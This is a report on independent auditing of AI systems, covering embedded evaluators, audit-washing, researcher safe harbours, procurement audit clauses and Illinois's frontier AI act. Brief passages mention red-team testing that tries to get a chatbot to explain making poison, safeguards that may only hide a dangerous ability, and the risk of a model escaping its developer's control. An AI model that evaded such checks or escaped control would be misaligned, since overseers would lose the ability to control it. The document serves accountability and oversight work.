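*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's law on frontier developers, argues that auditors should also repeat the developer's tests of what the model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the safety policy could control the risks it is meant to address. If those tests are too easy, repeating them would only produce the same useless scores, so the auditor has to judge the policy itself, against a standard that doesn't come from the developer.

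On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked US Senate leaders to ensure that any federal law would give the government, not AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits and for states to remain free to add their own rules. Their letter cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers.

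The letter would allow a private firm, rather than civil servants, to do the auditing, provided the firm was independent and the government had set the standards. Brundage and colleagues propose something fairly similar, but they treat a legal duty as a hedge, while the coalition insists on one.

Public rules may also need to apply earlier than most audits do. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the US happened while companies were still developing and testing the models. An audit just before release would have come too late. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of research protocols, which would give an inspector something to enforce during development.

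### What a bank examiner can do

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies for the long term. They would have almost the same access as the company's own risk staff and could publish their findings with limited redactions. He cited banking as a precedent, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objects that bank supervisors have far more power than Amodei's evaluators, who could only investigate and report. Her comments to CNBC appear in a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). She says resident government examiners at a large bank can use internal systems and question staff. They can also order the bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management, and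 in an extreme case close it.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for the main developers, agrees that evaluators have no veto. But he says they can document a risk the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. The warning could matter a good deal in a later lawsuit, because a developer that had read it couldn't easily claim it didn't know about the risk.

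Hill also thinks that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Anthropic could set up such a department today without government help.

Evaluators have tried to answer part of this objection. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, frontier companies would neither own nor govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Companies would also embed several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements. These conditions would make the reports more trustworthy but wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

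The conditions may also leave a subtler pressure in place. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's longer independence standard, partly because it can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Unlike a bank examiner, an evaluator needs the company's invitation, and one who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody mentions it.

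Hill's objection is weaker against Amodei's proposals as a whole. In June he had also asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. Evaluators inside the company, backed by an agency with that power, would be much closer to bank supervision. If Congress passed only the part about evaluators, her objection would apply in full.

Governments have less to set up to inspect AI that ordinary firms use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. These examiners already have a right of entry, so they don't need the bank to agree to an audit clause.

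### How public inspectors fail

Hill concedes that bank supervision has a mixed record. Supervisors did not prevent major bank failures, and after a crisis critics often accuse them of having been too close to the banks. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 shows that finding problems is not enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks. Federal Reserve supervisors had access and powers that AI evaluators lack, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

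Public inspection would also be hard to staff. Inspectors of frontier AI would need skills for which the companies pay very well, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors. An understaffed agency might rely on the developer's engineers to explain the systems it inspects, which would bring back some of the dependence that public inspection was supposed to end.

Public inspectors can also be secretive. The Trump administration's framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, is confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they had disclosed very little about how they test models. If the public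 can't read the criteria, it can't tell whether an official's approval means more than a hired auditor's.

People can request a public agency's records and sue if it refuses, and legislators can summon its director. They usually have no such rights against a private auditor hired by the developer.

A compromise would keep private auditors but stop companies from choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. It argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. This is slightly overstated, since British and American government institutes also do testing, but it describes most of the market.

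### When an audit gives false comfort

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised the other worry in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors of large organisations can rarely check the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for checking its work. He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government.

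In the city's case, an auditor of this kind would ask the vendor for its bias-testing procedure, the signed test records and the minutes of the meeting that reviewed them. All of these could be in order even if the software flags honest claimants at twice the rate the contract allows. The council would read a favourable report and probably worry less than before.

Power described two ways audits go wrong inside an organisation. Managers may set up an office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or staff may take the audit so seriously that they put it ahead of the work it is meant to check, like a caseworker who writes excellent notes but makes poor decisions. He also observed that scandals rarely discredit auditing itself. People blame the particular auditor and call for more audits.

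Many of the auditors Power had in mind were public bodies inspecting other public bodies, so replacing hired AI auditors with civil servants would not address his criticism. A government would address it better by having the inspectors re-run old claims through the fraud software, as an engineer would, and spend less time on the vendor's paperwork.

Fear of lawsuits could push auditors back towards checking paperwork. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), relays one commenter's view that, if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can give a yes-or-no answer on whether the vendor kept its test records, but usually not on whether the software is fair to disabled claimants, because that depends on which errors count and how many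 are too many. A cautious auditor might answer only the question about records, correctly, and leave the council with almost none of the information it needs.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied this worry to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), written for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. They warned that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, could give false assurance that a company follows laws and norms. The term "audit-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which is when a company advertises environmental virtues it doesn't have.

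An audit report can be accurate and still give false comfort if the company overstates what it covers. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, issued a press release presenting an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and found that it covered one narrow use. It didn't examine the analysis of candidates' faces, for which critics had attacked the company.

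NTIA considers it critical for auditors to disclose their scope and methods. Disclosure would help a careful reader like Engler more than a job applicant, who will probably never see the report.

### How an audit scheme can protect the company

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is more practical than Power. It wants outside assessment to work, and its September 2026 guidance, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, describes eight factors it considers necessary. The guidance warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than people. It mentions New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

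An audit could protect a company in court. Suppose the fraud software wrongly cuts off a tenant's housing benefit and she sues the vendor. The vendor produces a certificate from an approved auditor as evidence that it took reasonable care. If the audit never tested for the error that hurt her, the certificate makes her case harder to win without improving the software. A legislature could reduce this danger by stating that a clean audit is no defence. Anthropic's framework takes a similar position on compliance with the federal rules.

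An audit scheme can also protect a company from competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that Bogen, who co-wrote CDT's guidance, has warned about "regulatory moats", rules that large firms can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Hill makes the same point about continuous bank supervision, so using public inspectors would not automatically avoid the problem.

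Bogen and her co-authors also note that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A frontier developer could pass a demanding audit of its model's biological weapons risk while a landlord uses the model to turn away disabled tenants. Even if the audit was sound, a headline saying that the developer had passed an independent safety audit would mislead those tenants.

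Even for the risks an assessment covers, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Bogen adds that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools. One obvious tool would be a legal duty to fix what the auditor finds.

### Which audits led to change

In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues classified audits by who carried them out and assessed what each kind had achieved. The auditors included regulators, law firms, civil-society groups, journalists, academics and consultants. Only some of the audits led to the accountability people wanted. The paper connects success with an audit's design, its methods and the institutions around it, so accurate measurement alone was not enough.

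This fits Bovens's account, in which evidence needs a forum that can impose consequences. But comparisons like this can't easily separate an audit's effect from other influences. A journalist's audit may seem effective because journalists choose scandals that were about to break anyway, and a consultant's audit may lead to fixes that outsiders never hear about.

The study also doesn't establish that audits make accountability worse on balance. That would require comparing similar organisations with and without audits and finding that the audited ones got less scrutiny or caused more harm. Power's argument rests on how institutions behave, and HireVue is a single case. Together they give good reason to expect narrow audits to create false comfort, but they don't show how common it is.

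### Audits nobody invited

Researchers and journalists sometimes test a system without asking the company. They choose the question themselves, and they don't need the company to hire them again.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's sex from photographs. It was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test several months later. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first study had not named, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. This is fairly good evidence that public embarrassment leads companies to fix their software, though nobody had measured Amazon's earlier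 error rate, so its software may have been improving too.

Outsiders have also found problems that a company's customers could hardly have noticed. Before she worked at Meta and then CDT, Bogen co-wrote a study of how Facebook delivers adverts. The researchers bought job adverts and asked Facebook to show them all to the same broad audience. The audience Facebook's software reached was 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. An employer who bought only one advert would have had nothing to compare it with.

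Public-records laws sometimes give outsiders more access. Rotterdam used software to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and in 2023 they and *WIRED* showed that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

Uninvited auditors need criteria as much as hired ones do. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The vendor replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements can be true, and mathematicians later proved that when the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses. ProPublica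 exposed a serious problem but couldn't settle which kind of fairness the courts should demand.

### Legal risk and the safe harbour

Uninvited auditors often have to break a company's terms of service. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it to, and the terms may forbid that. The company can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

In the summer of 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political advertising with the help of volunteers. That same summer AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group, ended a study of how Instagram ranks pictures after what it described as a threat from Facebook. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Privacy can be a legitimate concern, but a company that doesn't want to be studied can also use it to justify blocking research.

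Outside researchers now face less criminal risk in the US. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the main anti-hacking law, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security research. But security research means looking for ways to break in, so someone who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women may have less protection than someone who shows that it leaks passwords. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law also needs to cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs.

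*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models fully protected outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged them. It proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). In return, the researchers would follow rules such as protecting private data and reporting a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

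It is hard to tell a researcher from someone who really wants the poison, because both send the same messages. A university or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, though this would favour well-connected academics over a local reporter. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who has made models reveal personal information from their training data, told the workshop that it can also be unclear whom to warn about a flaw. A flaw in one developer's model affects every company that builds on it.

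It is hard to say how much research the present rules prevent, because studies that nobody starts leave no record. Geiger told the same workshop that real examples of abandoned research would be very helpful in arguing for protection, which suggests that advocates did not have many.

A safe harbour also wouldn't give outsiders access to unreleased models, training logs or internal memos, such as one in which a manager overruled the safety team. They could not have examined the models behind the summer's cyberattacks before those attacks happened. But they can test the chatbot the public uses, and so check some of what a hired auditor reports. If the auditor concludes that a public chatbot refuses to help with poisons, and a graduate student gets a recipe from it in an afternoon, readers have good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

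## What an audit clause must say to give an auditor real access

A public body that buys software can examine it much more closely than an uninvited researcher can, because it can refuse to sign until the contract gives it the access it wants. The Houston Independent School District lacked such access. It rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical method sold by the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated the method as a trade secret and would not reveal it to the district or the teachers. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor hired anyone else to check them.

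The teachers' union sued, and the district, not SAS, had to defend the scores in court. The union's expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite seeing far more of the computer code than any teacher could. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the union's claim of unfair procedure go forward because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He let SAS keep its trade secrets, reasoning that if a public employer's secret method denies people a fair procedure, the remedy is to drop the policy. The case settled that autumn, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while nobody could verify them.

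### Who may audit, and when

Suppose the city from the earlier examples buys a second tool, which reads housing-benefit applications and recommends whether each applicant is eligible. The vendor builds it on a frontier developer's model. The city's lawyers might base their first draft of the audit clause on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). "High-risk" is the EU AI Act's category for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits. The clauses are a non-binding template, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

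The template lets the city do the audit itself or appoint an independent auditor. A weaker contract would require an auditor "acceptable to the vendor", and the vendor could then reject every candidate with enough expertise to find embarrassing problems. Vendors can fairly object to being audited by a direct competitor, and the city can address this by listing the grounds on which a vendor may refuse an auditor.

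The template allows one audit per calendar year, and another after any "substantial modification" of the system. A change counts only if the supplier did not foresee it in its own initial assessment, and only if it affects compliance or the tool's purpose. A supplier could therefore avoid an extra audit by listing "periodic model updates" as foreseen. Even for an unforeseen change, the city might have to show that compliance had suffered before it could get an audit to check. The Commission's 2021 standard clauses for firms that process personal data have a better trigger, "indications of non-compliance", which a sudden rise in refused applications would presumably meet.

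The template sets no notice period, so the vendor will probably propose one. Thirty days is reasonable for gathering documents, but it is long enough for the vendor to restore an old setting and coach its staff. The city could accept thirty days' notice for the yearly audit and ask for two working days' notice after a serious complaint. It should also require the vendor to preserve all logs and settings from the moment notice arrives.

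### Scope, records and people

An audit clause limited to "compliance with the security requirements" would let the auditor check the vendor's passwords but not its wrongful refusals. Under the EU template, the auditor can check every obligation in the clauses, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. But the template leaves the buyer to fill in the required level of accuracy in an annex. If the city forgets to do so, the auditor can still examine accuracy but will have no figure to compare it with.

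A right to inspect records is also worthless if the vendor never kept any. The template requires automatic logs for the life of the contract, but the vendor has to keep only the logs it controls, and a vendor that rents its model may not control the logs of what the model did. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, left a different gap in a March 2026 draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft asked contractors for "existing commercial documentation" sufficient to show compliance, so a contractor that had never written a test report could argue that it did not need to write one.

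For the eligibility tool, each log entry should contain the application, the model version, the recommendation and the caseworker's final decision. The vendor should keep the entries for at least as long as an applicant can appeal.

Documents rarely explain why someone ignored a bad test result, so the auditor also needs to talk to people. The template requires the supplier to make staff available for interviews and to open its premises. If the contract provides only for "a designated representative", the auditor may have to ask someone in sales about an eligibility threshold that an engineer chose. The auditor should be able to choose whom to interview and to meet them without their manager.

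### What each kind of access can show

An auditor can learn quite a lot with only black-box access to the eligibility tool. For example, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the recommendations keep differing in the same direction, the name is affecting them.

The number of tests an auditor can run matters more than many contract drafters might expect. Suppose the contract allows the tool to wrongly refuse no more than 0.5% of eligible applicants, and the auditor runs 300 randomly chosen past applications from eligible people without finding a wrong refusal. A tool that wrongly refused 1% of them, twice the limit, would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The result therefore shows, with about 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 1%. To confirm the 0.5% limit with the same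 confidence, the auditor needs about 600 applications without an error. A clause that caps the auditor at 300 queries makes this finding impossible, however helpful the vendor is otherwise.

The auditor also has to test the service as it is actually used. Law Zava, who writes about running AI systems in companies, warns in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not reveal how that service behaves. The vendor's instructions to the model, its filters and its database of benefit rules can all change the answer.

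Black-box tests have deeper limits, which Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues describe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and when they find a failure they often can't tell what caused it. White-box access, which lets an auditor examine the model's weights, helps with both problems. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an application would change the recommendation most, and use this to search for failures systematically. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether a safeguard has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

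Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data and internal test results. These show what the vendor knew and decided. Emails might reveal that its engineers saw the tool refusing people with irregular wages and released it anyway, which testing could not uncover. But documents can't establish that the tool works as they describe.

White-box audits of frontier models are still unusual, and on the Brundage scale they begin only at AAL-3. The GSA's final clause gives agencies something between black-box and white-box access. For AI agents, it requires a summary of the recorded steps, such as which sources the system retrieved and which model handled the request. Zava quotes the clause's caveat that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary could show an auditor that the tool had retrieved an out-of-date benefit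 rule, but it might be of little use if the tool had retrieved the right rule and still refused the applicant.

For the eligibility tool, several thousand black-box tests and the vendor's internal documents would probably answer most of the council's questions. White-box access is worth insisting on when a very rare failure would be catastrophic, or when the buyer suspects someone is hiding something.

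In Houston, the union's expert had some of the code, but it wasn't enough. A contract could require the vendor to supply whatever code, data and settings an auditor needs to re-run a past decision and get the same result, rather than list specific items to hand over. This is harder with language models because they can answer the same question differently each time. The vendor would have to record the model version and the settings that control randomness. Even then, for some hosted models the auditor might only be able to check that the original answer is typical.

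### Secrecy, cost and the duty to fix

A vendor can fairly ask the auditor to protect its code and its other customers' data. But if the contract also treats the auditor's findings as the vendor's confidential information, the council couldn't discuss them in public, even though the auditor could tell a procurement officer that the tool refuses too many disabled applicants. The EU template entitles the buyer to publish the audit's conclusions, while the Commission's data-processing clauses require the parties to give audit results to the data-protection regulator on request. The city should add that its auditor may report suspected lawbreaking to a regulator without asking the vendor.

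Cost can defeat an audit right just as easily. If the contract lets the vendor bill for its help at its usual rates, two engineers working full-time for four weeks at $400 an hour would cost the city $128,000, possibly more than the auditor's fee. Under the EU template, the buyer pays the auditor and a "reasonable fee" for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. The supplier also can't stop cooperating because of a fee dispute. This split seems fair, although a fixed cap would be safer for a small city.

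An auditor's report changes little if the supplier can ignore it. Under the template, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. A drafting error weakens this, because the duty to repair applies when the supplier breaks its obligations "under this article", which is the article on audits. Read literally, the deadline covers a supplier that refuses an interview but not one whose tool is inaccurate. A separate article requires the supplier to correct any breach it has reason to know about, so a court might well reach a sensible result, but that article doesn't let the buyer set a deadline. The city should change "this article" to "these clauses".

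The last term covers what happens if the vendor refuses access altogether. Many contracts would leave the city with only the right to terminate, which it won't use if it has no other way to process applications. The vendor is more likely to believe a smaller penalty, such as withholding 20% of the monthly fee until the auditor gets in. The city might also treat any requirement the auditor couldn't check as failed, so that the vendor can't gain by hiding a bad result.

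The Commission gives much less help to buyers of AI that is not high-risk. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the lighter version of the template had no default terms on compliance and audit, and that most purchases would probably fall under it. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells called the changes in the Commission's 2025 revision "really minor".

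### Why suppliers want limits

If the vendor sold its tool to 400 cities and each used its right to a yearly audit, it would face about eight new audits a week. Its engineers would spend much of their time answering the same questions. Each visiting auditor might also see data about another city's applicants, and each extra person with access to the code or weights is someone a thief could bribe or whose account a thief could hack.

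Suppliers also worry about trade secrets. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the GSA gave way on this in its second draft, in June, which expressly spared contractors from disclosing proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. This is understandable, since a leaked model could cost a developer far more than the contract is worth. But if the vendor alone decides what counts as a trade secret, the city could end up in the same position as Houston. One compromise is to show the secret material only to an independent auditor, who tells the city whether the requirement is met and keeps the details private.

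European banks have faced the same problem under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance. When a technology supplier supports a bank's critical or important functions, Article 30 applies in full, and the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and the regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", in the text reproduced by Cyberday, a compliance-software company. Other contracts and the supplier's own policies may not limit those rights. Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) shows that the whole agreement must also be in one written document, which makes it harder to hide a restriction in a linked web page that the supplier can edit.

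In a question to the European supervisors, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, one person called DORA's wording on "unrestricted rights" "very troublesome". But under the next line of DORA, the bank can agree with the supplier on another way of getting assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights.

The *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, reproduced by Advisera, lets banks use pooled audits where appropriate. Several banks that share a supplier organise one audit and share the findings. If 40 cities pooled a $200,000 audit of the eligibility tool in the same way, each would pay $5,000, and the vendor would host one audit team instead of 40. Banks can also use certificates and the supplier's existing audit reports, though they may not rely on these alone over time.

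A pooled audit tends to cover what the customers have in common. It could find a fault in the vendor's software, but probably not one caused by a single city's choice of threshold or its outdated list of rents. The city should therefore keep its right to a separate audit of its own settings, and perhaps agree not to repeat what the pooled audit has covered.

Casper and colleagues suggested ways to protect the model itself. An auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's office, or send instructions to a system that runs white-box tests without handing over the weights. The developer would want to check what the auditor takes out of the room. The contract should let the developer remove secrets but not unwelcome conclusions, and should name a neutral person to settle disputes over what counts as a secret.

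### The US government's clause

The GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), K. Sophie Will of the news site FedScoop explains that the agency adopted it as a deviation from its existing rules, so contracting officers can use it before the formal rulemaking. The clause covers purchases of large language models and of products that have one as a material feature. It would not cover an older kind of statistical score, like Houston's.

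The GSA clause's most useful term for an auditor gives agencies the right to run their own automated tests of the system, as configured for government users, for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else they choose. The March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret. Secrecy prevents a vendor from preparing the model for the questions, but it also makes the results hard for the vendor to dispute. In the June draft, the GSA responded by promising contractors enough information to understand an adverse decision and fix the problem. An agency could do this by sharing a few dozen failed examples and keeping the rest of the test for next time.

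The government made a concession during the negotiations. In March, contractors had to provide the tools for automated testing, but the final clause requires only "best efforts" to do so, according to Zava. A vendor whose system has no suitable interface could say that it tried. A buyer can avoid this argument by running one full test during the pilot, before signing.

Agencies can also suspend use of the model at any time, which is a strong remedy. Will notes that the June draft had tied suspension to performance problems. If an agency ends the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for shutdown costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

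### When the vendor rents its model

Suppose that in April the eligibility tool begins to refuse 19% of applications, up from 12%. The city calls in its auditor, who reads the vendor's logs, interviews its engineers and finds that the vendor changed nothing. The most likely explanation is that the frontier developer updated its model or adjusted a filter. The auditor asks the developer what changed in April, but the developer has no contract with the city and doesn't have to reply.

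The vendor can't help much either, because it can't pass on a right it doesn't have. Suppose the developer's standard terms let the vendor send requests and receive answers, offer it a yearly security report, forbid it to reverse-engineer the model, and allow the developer to retire a model on 60 days' notice. The auditor can see every request the vendor sent and every answer it received, but nothing that happened between them. The notice period is realistic. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told its customers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 61 days later.

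A flow-down term, which obliges a supplier to pass a duty on to its own suppliers, is supposed to fill this gap. The audit duties in the EU template bind only "the Supplier". As a partial substitute, the template requires the vendor's technical documentation to describe any pre-trained model the vendor used and the model's licence terms, so the city would at least discover the problem before April.

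Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, makes duties flow down to subcontractors. A firm that processes personal data for a customer must let the customer, or an auditor the customer appoints, inspect it. If the firm subcontracts some of the processing, it must impose the same data-protection duties on the subcontractor, and it remains fully liable to the customer if the subcontractor fails to meet them. If the vendor sends applications to the developer's servers, the developer would ordinarily be such a subcontractor. But these duties concern how personal data is handled. A European city could use them to check whether the developer had trained a model on its applicants' bank statements without permission, but they would be much less help in finding out why refusals went up.

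The GSA tried three versions of flow-down in seven months. In March, it made the contractor responsible for any AI provider's compliance, whether or not the two had a subcontract, but this gave the government no access to the provider's records. In June, it defined four roles in the supply chain, from the developer of the model to the firm that delivers the finished product, and gave each its own duties.

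Suppliers objected to the duties. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called them unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a contractor is using it. In a comment quoted by Will, Bruce Andrews of the chip maker Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

The final clause mostly follows that principle. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies to subcontractors that both work on the model and handle government data. It should therefore cover a frontier developer that runs the model on its own servers, because the government's questions pass through them, but not a developer whose open weights the contractor runs on its own machines. This distinction makes sense for privacy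 but is less suited to an audit of accuracy or bias, because errors and bias often come from the way the developer trained the model, regardless of who handles the data later.

Flow-down also doesn't guarantee an outside check. The contractor can use attestations from its subcontractors as part of its proof of compliance, and an attestation is only the subcontractor's word. Under ordinary contract law, only the vendor can enforce a duty that the developer owes to it, unless the contract gives the city that power too. A vendor that depends on the developer for its whole product may not want to enforce that duty.

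The city could redraft its contract like this:

| Original term | Redrafted term | Difference in April |
|---|---|---|
| The city may inspect the vendor's systems and records. | The city's auditor may also test the developer's model directly, in the version and settings the tool uses, with at least 5,000 requests. | The auditor can tell whether the fault is in the model or the vendor's software. |
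| The vendor will tell the city about material changes. | The contract names the model version. Before a switch, the city gets the old and new versions side by side for 30 days. | The city sees the jump in refusals before any applicant does. |
| The vendor is responsible for its suppliers. | The vendor must get the developer to keep records of changes for three years and show them to the auditor in confidence. The city can enforce this itself. | The developer has to answer the auditor's question. |
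| The developer's terms of use apply. | The vendor must obtain the developer's permission for good-faith testing, including attempts to make the model fail. | The developer can't close the auditor's account for asking awkward questions. |
| The city may terminate for a serious breach. | If the developer refuses access, the vendor must report it within five days. The city may withhold 20% of the fee or require a different model. | The vendor loses money for as long as the refusal lasts. |

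The second row borrows from the GSA's clause, which requires a contractor to use reasonable efforts to provide the new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. If another firm controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that firm's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor. Zava doesn't read "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee, which even the federal government did not get.

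A frontier developer would probably refuse most of the terms in the table to a vendor backed by only one small city. Forty cities buying together would have a better chance of getting them. A state can also bind developers by statute, as Illinois has by giving auditors access rights.

Alternatively, the vendor could build the tool on an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The auditor could then have full white-box access without the developer's permission, and the model would change only when the vendor changed it. The auditor would still lack access to the developer's training records, and the tool might make more mistakes if the open model were weaker.

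The city can test the tool without the developer's cooperation, provided its contract with the vendor permits regular testing. It can collect 600 old applications whose correct outcomes it knows, keep them secret from the vendor, and run them through the live tool every Monday. The tests would not show what the developer had changed, but if the new version had started refusing eligible people at anything like the rate in the example, the city would have known within a week.

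## What the new frontier AI laws require of an audit

Illinois will require frontier developers by statute to let in outside auditors, which a small city can't do by contract. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which made Illinois the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit duty begins in 2028, so nobody has yet done an audit under the act.

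### Whom the Illinois act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for later fine-tuning also count toward the computing threshold. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check, but it may miss dangerous models as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

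The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Discrimination and ordinary errors fall outside the definition, so an Illinois auditor would have no reason to ask why the city's eligibility tool began refusing more applications in April.

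### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the act that requires the framework. That section also requires a public report with each new model and regular summaries to the state of the risks from models used inside the company, so the auditor must check these too.

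The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the protection of model weights. The act doesn't set any of the thresholds.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before each release 20 biology students will try a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, and that it will hold the model back if more than half succeed. Nine succeed, and the company releases the model. The auditor can check that the test took place, that the scores are genuine and that the managers who approved the release saw them. The company complied on all three points. The audit does not cover whether nine successes out of 20 is too many. Even the auditor's recommendations are supposed to concern the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance".

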